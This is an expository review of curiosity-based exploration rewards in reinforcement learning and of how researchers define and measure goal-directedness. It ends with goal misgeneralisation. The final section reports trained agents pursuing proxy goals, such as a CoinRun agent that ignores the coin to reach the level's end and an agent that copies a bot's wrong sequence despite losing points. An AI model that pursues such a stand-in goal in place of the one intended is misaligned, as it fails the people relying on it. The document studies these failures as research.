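Suppose a hallway leads to three rooms, each with a one-pixel screen. In the dark room, the pixel is always off. In the switch room, it lights up whenever the agent presses a switch. In the television room, it is on or off at random, with equal probability. The agent observes where it is and whether the pixel is on.

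| Objective | Reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | $1/\sqrt{n(s')}$ | Keeps touring all the rooms |
| Prediction error | $\lVert\hat{x}'-x'\rVert^2$ | Learns the switch, then stays with the television |
| Random network distillation | $\lVert\hat{g}(x')-g(x')\rVert^2$ | Visits each room until its pictures are familiar |
| Disagreement | $\mathrm{Var}_i[\hat{x}'_i]$ | Tries the switch and the television, then leaves both |
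| Information gain | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta\mid h,x')\,\Vert\,p(\theta\mid h)\big)$ | Presses the switch until it knows what it does |
| Learning progress | Error before an update minus error after it | Practises with the switch, then leaves |

Here $n(s')$ is the number of times the agent has visited the next state. The agent earns 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth, so it keeps heading for the states it has visited least. Counting works poorly with images, because the agent rarely sees the same one twice. A screen of 10 by 10 random black-or-white pixels, for example, can show about $10^{30}$ pictures. Some methods therefore use pseudo-counts, which infer an effective count from how much a predictor's probability for an observation changes after training on that observation once more.

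Prediction error is the difference between the next observation, $x'$, and a network's forecast of it, $\hat{x}'$. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) also rewarded errors but changed what the network has to predict. A network *g* with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network, $\hat{g}$, learns to reproduce the list. Networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. An agent watching a television with only two pictures has no reason to stay once $\hat{g}$ has learned the numbers for both.

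Disagreement methods use several predictors and reward the agent for the variance of their forecasts. If each predictor estimated the television's odds from its own 10 observations, the variance of their estimates would be about 0.025. After 100 observations each, it would be about 0.0025, so this reward also shrinks with more data.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about θ, the unknown facts about the environment, given its history *h*. If the agent thinks the switch is equally likely to work or to be broken, one press removes the uncertainty and provides one bit of information. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) treats information gain as the ideal objective but notes that it is usually impossible to compute, because the agent would have to maintain a probability for every way the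 world might work. Disagreement is one approximation that is practical to compute.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) tested the prediction-error reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two robot simulations and two 3D mazes. The agents never received the game score. They also received no signal that an episode had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded with 1 for every step it stays alive will get a high score.

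The agents predicted a compressed description of the screen. In one version, a network trained to guess the agent's action from the screens before and after it produced this description, and the agent outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In another version, a random network produced the description, and the agent outscored a random player in 70% of the games. For most of training, the figures were about 71% and 67%. Predicting raw pixels worked badly wherever the researchers tried it, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score in some games, but worse than random players in others.

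Breakout shows why the scores rose. The player scores points by bouncing a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As bricks disappear, the patterns become more varied and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore earns more curiosity reward by staying alive and hitting bricks, and the points are a by-product. Dying also returns the agent to familiar opening scenes in many other games.

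This does not show that curiosity produces a drive to survive or to win. If losing a life led to a scene the agent had never seen, the same reward would favour dying. The link between curiosity and score also depends on the game. In Pong, the curious agent's rallies grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising bounces. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator. Burda and colleagues suggest that scores often rise because designers make games that keep showing players something new. A random player is also a low standard, so beating it in 75% of games is weak evidence that the agent plays well.

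### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors. The first level has 24 rooms. Points can be hundreds of steps apart, so agents trained only on the score tend to make little progress.

Burda and colleagues found that agents trained with random network distillation and no score consistently discovered more than half of these rooms, and one run found 21. With the best setting, four of five runs reached a highest episode score of 6,700, but the agents did not sustain it. Picking up a key was rewarding only while it was unfamiliar, so the agents had no incentive to keep doing it.

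These runs counted novelty that the agent could find after "game over". Otherwise, a jump towards a secret room would seem to risk all the agent's future discoveries, when a failed jump only means replaying the opening.

The better-known results come from agents that also received the game score as a reward. They averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without the curiosity reward and 4,753 for an average human player. The best agent often found 22 rooms but rarely finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player has to leave easier doors shut to save two keys for the final two doors. The curiosity reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh the immediate points for using them.

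Once these agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agents' experience. The reward had no term for danger, though an observer might think the agents liked it.

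### The noisy television

The prediction-error agent stays in the television room because its error there can never reach zero. Suppose it forecasts a value *p* for the pixel, which is 1 when on and 0 when off. Its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^2+\tfrac12p^2=\tfrac14+\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The best forecast for the television is 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25 however long the agent watches. The error for the switch falls to zero, so an agent rewarded for prediction error eventually gets the highest reward in the building from the television. An agent rewarded for learning progress leaves the television because its error there has stopped falling, which makes its reward 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

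Elmoznino and colleagues prove a general version of this for surprisal, which measures prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened:

$$\text{expected surprisal}=\text{information gain}+\text{irreducible noise}.$$

When the agent first presses the switch, expected surprisal is one bit, all of it information. Expected surprisal is also one bit when the agent watches a television whose odds it knows, but all of it is noise. The two rewards are equal at the first press, so the agent can't use surprisal alone to determine which room it can learn from.

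Burda and colleagues tested curious agents in a nine-room maze, with and without a television. When the television was present, the agents had an action that switched it to a random channel. They also earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room. Without the television, the agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. With it, they learned far more slowly, although some still succeeded after long training.

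Randomness in an agent's own actions can have the same effect as the television. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random, so an agent at the boundary could never predict whether its next step would take it across.

### Proposed remedies

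One remedy is to predict only what the agent's actions affect, which is what features learned by guessing those actions are meant to capture. This should filter out a television across the street, but it is less likely to work when the agent holds the remote control. Random network distillation removes chance from the prediction target, since *g* always gives the same numbers for the same picture. However, a large noisy screen keeps producing pictures that $\hat{g}$ has not been trained on.

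In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward learning progress instead. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the expected old error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. If the error falls from 0.25 to 0.04, the reward is log(0.25/0.04), or about 1.83. If it stays at 0.25, the reward is zero.

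They compared LPM with other methods in Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They replaced the usual reward with three reward points at random locations. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. These results show how much of the car's range of positions and speeds each method explored:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
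|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error, features from guessing actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt LPM the least, but its lead over disagreement is uncertain because there were only five runs and LPM's noisy result had a margin of 14.6 points. Disagreement also explored more than LPM without noise. In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, LPM visited 1,434 when a wall displayed random pixels and, judging by its reported average, about 1,269 without noise. Noise should not improve exploration, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

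Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their reward is at least proportional to information gain and that the two reach zero together. This is a weaker result than their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain.

Learning progress can be measured by changes in a network's weights as well as by changes in its error. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) uses the weights because error can stay flat, or even rise, while the network is still changing in useful ways. A reward based on the change in error would then show no progress. The paper treats its own measure as another proxy for a quantity that nobody has defined exactly.

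Disagreement has a different weakness. It scores each step of a plan separately, so if one unknown fact affects ten steps, the agent gets full credit for all ten, even though learning the fact once would remove the uncertainty it causes in all of them. *CIG* (2026) reduces this double counting by taking the earlier steps into account when scoring each one.

Elmoznino and colleagues investigated whether a sequence model that adapts its predictions to what it has just read could be used to calculate the reward with little compute. They prove that no formula built from a finite number of the model's predictions equals expected information gain in every environment, even if those predictions are ideal. In a simpler setting, where the result of each action does not depend on the current state, the predictions can be used to approach information gain over long sequences.

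An objective can also be at fault even when the agent optimises it perfectly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and keeping a changing display of random digits and colours. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. The agent will hear the alarm if it rings, whichever option it chooses, and it already knows how the display works.

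Inspection gives the agent strictly more evidence about the world, but Viteri and colleagues prove that the best policy for two prediction-based rewards skips it at any discount factor below 1. The best policy for a count-based reward also skips it over 64 steps or more. An empowerment reward also favours the display, because the buttons influence its digits. Some rewards for changes in belief also fail, since their total depends on how the evidence is split into steps. Rewarding the total information gained, without discounting, does favour better exploration whenever there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability.

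### Rewarding unpredictable futures

Mohamed and colleagues built a curiosity reward from the contrastive critic that goal-reaching agents use. Their method, C-TeC, trains the critic in much the same way, then reverses the sign of its score, so the agent earns more when the critic considers the actual future a poor match:

$$r=-f(s,a,s_f)=\lVert\phi(s,a)-\psi(s_f)\rVert.$$

With a perfect critic, the expected reward would be

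$$\mathbb{E}[r]=H(S_f\mid s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_f)\big].$$

The first term is high when many different futures could follow, and the second is high when those futures are common in the buffer. The agent therefore prefers states that it has seen before but can't easily predict. Suppose the stored futures are divided equally among the hallway and the three rooms. If an agent in the hallway is equally likely to be in any of the four next, the two terms are 2 bits and −2 bits, for a total of 0. If an agent in the dark room always stays there, the terms are 0 and −2 bits, for a total of −2, so the agent does better in the hallway.

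The television room offers no advantage over the dark room. If the agent always stays there, the random pixel adds one bit to the first term, but it also makes each future half as common in the buffer, which subtracts one bit from the second term. Mohamed and colleagues tested this on a grid with a noisy region, and C-TeC still covered the entire grid.

Real critics are imperfect, which helps exploration because places the critic has not yet learned to predict earn extra reward. As in single-goal exploration, the critic needs separate networks for $\phi$ and $\psi$. Replacing them with one network led to poor exploration.

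The main tests used an ant in a maze, a humanoid in a U-maze, a robot arm with a cube, and the survival game Craftax-Classic. In the robot tasks, the researchers counted the distinct positions that the ant, the humanoid or the cube reached during training:

| Task | C-TeC, 30 million steps | C-TeC, 50 million | C-TeC, 500 million | Older model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, hardest maze | 1,119 | 1,916 | 2,500 | 849 |
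| Humanoid, U-maze | 102 | 143 | 230 | 31 |
| Arm, moving a cube | 31,150 | 40,000 | 135,000 | 35,000 |

A method from 2015 rewards the agent for errors in a learned model of the environment. C-TeC covered more states than random network distillation, ICM (a prediction-error method) and APT (which rewards distance from previously visited states). In Craftax-Classic, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than random network distillation, ICM and a count-based method.

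The closest competitor was ETD, which rewards states that take a long time to reach from those earlier in the episode. ETD did about as well as C-TeC in the ant maze and better with the arm, while C-TeC did better with the humanoid and in Crafter. In an example with a branching path, C-TeC stayed at a fork with several possible futures ahead, while ETD went to the deepest point and tried to stay there.

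With C-TeC, the humanoid learned to jump over the wall of the U-maze, which it did not learn to do with any of the other exploration methods. Humanoids trained to reach goals had done something similar with 256-layer networks, but C-TeC's policy had only two hidden layers. The tasks aren't equivalent, since C-TeC's humanoid did not have to land near a target, but getting over the wall does not in itself require a very deep policy.

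### More data and larger networks

Curious agents generally explore more the longer they train, but the gains vary. Between 50 million and 500 million steps, C-TeC's coverage rose by 30% for the ant, 61% for the humanoid and 238% for the arm's cube. The ant may have gained least because its maze has a limited number of places to visit.

Agents in the 2018 experiments also did better at larger scale. In Super Mario Bros., after the same number of updates, agents that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once had explored much more than agents that learned from 128. The agents with 2,048 copies discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that also received the score averaged 7,570 points with 32 copies and 1.6 billion frames, and 10,070 with 1,024 copies and about ten times as many frames.

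There is little recent work on network size. Nobody seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' depth experiments with a curiosity reward. *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (2025) compared predictors of 1, 3 and 10 layers in random network distillation, but its agents learned from a fixed dataset, so depth could not affect exploration.

A larger predictor would not necessarily improve random network distillation. If the predictor learned to copy the random network perfectly, it would make no errors anywhere, and the agent would earn no reward for entering a room it had never seen. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training the predictor on many handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell only as it saw more of them in training, so it had not simply copied the random network. This result is reassuring for the networks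 of 2018, but much larger ones might behave differently.

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 intrinsic objectives with the same kind of world model, a network that predicts the results of actions and lets an agent practise on those predictions. The agents explored without a task reward, and separate networks then learned tasks inside the resulting models. Curiosity objectives did best overall. On 25 simulated control tasks, many methods matched task-trained agents after a million steps of exploration. In Craftax-Classic, with images as input, the best method reached 51% of the task-trained score after five million steps. Plain prediction error did particularly well there, while many objectives based on skills or on spreading out over states were no better than random exploration.

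### A target that moves

When a curious agent succeeds, it loses its reason for going back, whereas an ant commanded to reach a cell has the same target however often it gets there. An agent that seeks learning progress will head for the switch room early in training and ignore it later, even though its reward formula stays the same. To predict where it will go next, an observer has to know what it has already learned. In single-goal exploration the reward also changes, but the goal is fixed, and the agent keeps using a path to it once it finds one.

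If the agent learns everything it can about its environment, information gain and learning progress are zero everywhere, so the objective no longer favours any policy over another. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers this desirable, because a curiosity reward that persists can distract an agent from its task. But if the agent has no task, nothing is left to direct its behaviour. Mohamed and colleagues see it as an advantage of C-TeC that its reward doesn't fade to zero. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they also find no stable pattern of behaviour that the agent could easily settle into, which suggests that it would keep changing where it goes.

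A target that has disappeared can also reappear. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) argues that existing curiosity methods lack a world model that persists and improves during an episode. If an agent's predictor forgets how the switch works, relearning it counts as progress, so the agent has a reason to return to the switch room.

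## When goal-reaching counts as goal-directedness

An ant that walks away from its goal to get round a wall seems to be pursuing something. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several definitions of what that means, and they disagree about reward-free agents. It helps to apply them to the same five cases:

- a thermostat
- an ant with a shallow network, which heads straight for its goal and gets stuck at a wall
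- an ant with a deep network, which first moves away from its goal to get round the wall
- a curious agent, which keeps moving to whatever is new
- an empowerment agent, which moves to where it has the most options and stays there

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we are justified in describing a system as an agent with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us to predict it. He calls this taking the intentional stance towards the system, "treating it as if it were a rational agent". Physics is the best way to predict the path of a falling stone, but for an animal it is usually easier to take the intentional stance.

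Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss two of Dennett's examples, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". For the computer, they consider the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo. It can play well without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. Similarly, the short description "it is going to the commanded cell" predicts the deep ant's route for every goal in the maze, but makes a false prediction about the shallow ant.

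### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. A device follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it, whereas an agent usually takes the best action for some goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{path}\mid\text{device})}.$$

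The test used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, the only possible goals. A path straight to one balloon was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. A path that ran in circles was more than 200 million times as probable for a device as for an agent. A path that followed the walls was also more probable for a device, even though an observer might say that the system "wants to avoid walls".

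The agent explanation can fit imperfect behaviour. One path took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, and the agent explanation still scored nearly 100,000 times higher than the alternative, because the balloon was so hard to reach by accident. When the goal changed partway along a path, the agent explanation scored higher only if the calculation allowed for such changes.

The result depends on which goals and rules the observer includes. A curious agent would seem bad at pursuing any one balloon, but good at pursuing novelty if the list of goals included novelty.

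### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly to show that good results can be accidental. The rock is very good at blocking water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

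The main example is a mouse on the middle square of three, with ice on the floor. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, these probabilities would swap. A mouse that learned about the change and started choosing left would be an agent.

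A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy's weights no longer change after training.

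Once training ends, the deep ant therefore belongs in the same category as the thermostat. It observes its own body and its goal but not the walls, so if someone moved a wall, it would try to follow its old route. A curious agent does better on this test as long as it keeps learning.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the test's result can depend on how a researcher draws the causal diagram. The formal version of the test identifies an agent in one diagram of a mouse and cheese but not in another of essentially the same situation.

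### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better than chance a goal predicts an agent's actions. The goal is a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success that is possible on *U*, they find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies form the set $\Pi_U$. For an agent with policy π that chooses among $|A|$ actions at each step,

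$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Using the most random policies avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and how good it is at achieving it.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

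A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since that behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. The thermostat gets the maximum score for controlling the temperature. Without the minus sign, it would still get the maximum after the rewiring, when it made every cold room colder.

The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, for a goal-conditioned agent, the outcomes should include the instruction. For example, a mouse might receive the command "left" or "right" with equal probability and always obey. If the outcome is only where the mouse ends up, no utility function predicts its moves better than chance, so its MEG is 0. Its MEG rises to 0.69 if the outcome also includes the command, because a utility function can then reward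 a match between the command and the mouse's location.

At the other extreme, any policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing the actions it performs. The outcomes used to define goals therefore have to exclude the actions themselves.

MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four in a windy grid beside a cliff. The best policy's goal-directedness score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score stayed between 32 and 36 when an algorithm instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent with a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set.

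### Evidence of planning

None of these tests shows whether an agent planned its detour or only learned which way to turn at each position. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for planning, which requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can get a box permanently stuck. The agent had no built-in model of the game. Bush and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the predicted route was direct at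 first, then changed to a longer one that avoided an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became better predictions of what it later did.

In levels with a short path and a long one, they then altered the network's activity to mark the short path as unused and the start of the long path as used. The agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer altered, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. A similar change to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of attempts. This is good evidence that the agent acted on its plans, but the evidence that it evaluated them comes mostly from examples.

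The Sokoban agent learned from an ordinary task reward, so the result doesn't show that reward-free training leads to planning. Its network also runs several rounds of computation before each move and keeps the results for later moves, while the deep ant's network makes a single pass. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network without memory, which makes planning in a deep ant more plausible. The maps show that the ant's critic scores the route round the wall correctly, but an actor could learn to follow that route without representing it as a whole.

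### Does a capable agent need a world model?

A world model, in the strict sense, is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have one, and that an observer can extract it by watching which goals the agent chooses.

For example, suppose an observer wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. The observer tells the agent to pull the lever ten times and offers it two targets. The agent can press a red button first and aim for at most *r* openings, or press a blue button first and aim for more than *r*. A competent agent picks the more likely target, so the observer can estimate how often the lever works from which button the agent presses first at different values of *r*. If it presses blue when *r* is 6 and red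 when *r* is 7, the typical number of openings is 7, so the lever probably works about 70% of the time.

In general, if *P* is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the extracted estimate,

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where *n* is the number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. With *P* = 0.5, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could must therefore know a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough. In a test with 20 states, the method recovered the environment fairly accurately from agents that failed completely at some goals.

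The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though random behaviour makes the extracted model less accurate.

The theorem doesn't settle the case of the deep ant, because the ant's command is a single position. The ant can't be told to do one thing ten times or to choose between two targets. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if its goals concern only the next step, but the ant's goals are hundreds of steps away, so that result doesn't apply either.

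An agent can have a world model without planning with it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The simplest curious agents use their predictor only to calculate the reward, and the policy chooses actions without using the predictor. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" so loosely that even a policy can count as containing one.

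### The five cases compared

These answers follow from the definitions, not from measurements of the agents:

| Case | Agent or device? | Would it adapt? | MEG | Does it plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Close to a tie | No | Maximum for temperature | No |
| Shallow ant | Probably a device | Only during training | Low for the commanded cell | No evidence |
| Deep ant | Agent | Only during training | High if outcomes include the command | Unknown |
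| Curious agent | Agent, if novelty is on the list of goals | Yes, while it learns | High if outcomes include what it has already seen | Depends on the method |
| Empowerment agent | Agent | Only during training | High for its destination | Depends on the method |

The behavioural tests distinguish the deep ant from the shallow one, but the causal test does not. Which test is more useful depends on what an observer wants to predict. In the maze where the ant trained, an observer can predict its behaviour very well from its goal. If the maze might change, the ant's inability to adapt matters more.

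The shallow ant's low score could mean that it isn't heading for the goal, or that it is but can't find the way. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that failure can reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of direction. Their language-model agent made more mistakes in larger grids with more walls, although its task was always to reach the goal square. Removing the wall would be a simple way to test the ant. If it then walked to every commanded cell, it had failed earlier because it lacked the ability to get around the wall.

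In an empty grid, the empowerment agent goes to the middle, so "it seeks options" and "it seeks the middle" predict the same path. An observer can only tell which description is better by changing the grid, for instance by adding a locked area and a key.

### Reaching any goal and having one

A goal-conditioned policy can reach many goals without having one of its own. A goal of its own should show up as a tendency that persists across commands, and MEG offers a way to test for this. When the outcomes leave out the command, the obedient mouse scores 0, while a mouse that went left whatever it was told would score 0.69.

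A researcher cannot look for such a goal by removing the command, because the ant's network always needs numbers for its goal input. Filling the input with zeros commands the ant to go to position (0, 0), so its behaviour would show how it responds to that command, not what it does without one.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Since no path leads to cheese, an observer can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for it from one that is wandering. MEG is zero for any goal that the agent can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse isn't after cheese, because any behaviour in this maze would get the same score.

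Contrastive agents behave in an orderly way even when their goal is impossible. An unreachable goal has zero occupancy whatever the agent does, so all actions score equally under the official objective. In the maze experiments with unreachable and imaginary goals, the critic still ranked actions by similarity to the goal, and the agents followed that ranking.

This behaviour has two possible explanations. The agent may be pursuing similarity instead of the commanded goal, or it may be pursuing the commanded goal with a mistaken belief about its location. Bastankhah and colleagues lean towards the second, and suggest that similarity encodes the agent's beliefs about where the goal is. This explanation fits well during training, because the critic lowers the similarity of places where the goal turns out not to be. Once training stops, no evidence can correct the supposed belief, and the two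 explanations predict the same behaviour.

How the policy responds to an unfamiliar command depends on how its network generalises. An ant trained on six goal cells might walk to a seventh when commanded to, or to whichever of the six its network treats as most similar. We can't tell which from its record on the six. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations tested, so its value may change in new ones.

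### Goals and how an agent sorts its experience

In all the definitions so far, the states are given and the question is which of them the agent pursues. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that goals also shape how an agent represents states. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions with equal rank form a single "telic state".

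Suppose you are walking to a park. If you only want to get there, every route belongs in the same category. If you also want coffee, you have to distinguish the routes that pass a café from the ones that don't. The idea that our categories depend on our goals comes from the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued that we group different objects together as cups because they all serve the same purpose.

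The ant's representations fit this theory only partly. Every posture at the far cell counts as the same goal only because the designers left posture out of the command. The critic learns its representations from which states follow which, and uses the same ones for every command. Training on a single goal comes closer to the theory, because the goal influences where the agent goes and therefore which states the critic learns to tell apart. If Amir and colleagues are right, an agent with a goal of its own should group situations by whether they matter to that goal, and researchers could look for this grouping inside a network.

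### From reward-free training to goal-directedness

The case that reward-free training produces goal-directed agents can be set out as follows:

1. Contrastive training changes the actor so that it favours actions that are more likely to lead to the commanded goal.
2. In a maze with walls, an actor can do this well only if it chooses actions for where they eventually lead, even when they first take it away from the goal.
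3. With a deep enough network and enough experience, training produces actors that do this well.
4. An agent is goal-directed towards an outcome if supposing that it acts to bring the outcome about predicts its behaviour, across many starts and commands, much better than chance or a simple rule does.
5. So training without a task reward can produce goal-directed agents.

The first premise is roughly true by design, although the critic's scores can be badly wrong before the agent first reaches the goal. The second holds for mazes with detours but not for open ground, where walking straight ahead is enough. The evidence for the third is good in ant mazes and weaker in the largest humanoid maze.

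Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Someone who accepts the causal definition would say the training process is goal-directed and the trained ant is not. Someone who requires planning would want to see plans inside the network before calling the ant goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that goal-directedness is an objective property. They argue that a score describes how well a model fits a system, and that many goals fit equally well. For example, "reach the cell" and "reach the cell within 900 steps" may predict the same path. They also doubt that researchers can settle the question by examining a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned.

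That experiment is weaker than it sounds because it used raw weights, which can differ greatly between networks that do the same thing. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, read routes from one network's activity. The point about competing goals is stronger, but it only limits how precisely an observer can name the goal. It doesn't make the deep ant as hard to distinguish from a random walker as a mouse is in a maze without cheese.

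### The objection that someone supplied the goal

A critic could accept all this and still say that the goal isn't the agent's, because a researcher typed in the coordinates of the cell or wrote the formula for curiosity or empowerment. On this view, the only goals involved are human ones.

This objection confuses where a goal came from with whether behaviour is directed at it. A taxi driver gets the destination from a passenger, but the destination still explains every turn the driver makes. Kenton and colleagues observe that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, and they treat this as an insight into such agents rather than a reason to dismiss them.

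People also supply less than the objection suggests. The curiosity formula doesn't specify a destination, and where the agent goes depends on what it has already seen. Nobody wrote down the similarity reward that guides contrastive agents either, and it predicts detours that the command alone doesn't.

The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that a goal-conditioned agent has a goal of its own. The taxi driver also has reasons for driving that don't depend on the passenger, such as earning a living. The ant's ability to reach commanded cells is not evidence that it has reasons of this kind.

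## What goals reward-free agents pursue

An agent's pursued goal can differ from the commanded one. This can go unnoticed in training, because several goals can produce identical behaviour until something changes. Similarly, if a taxi driver gets every passenger to the airport by following the airport bus, nobody will notice until the bus takes a different route.

### Stand-ins for the commanded goal

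In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

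The reward was correct in every training level, but "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same total in those levels, and the second was probably easier to learn. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even when trained without those levels, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

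*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition of that term to systems trained without rewards. The definition also requires that the system could quickly learn the intended task in the new situation, since otherwise its failure might only show a lack of ability. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When later paired with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent still followed, even though it lost points and could observe the loss.

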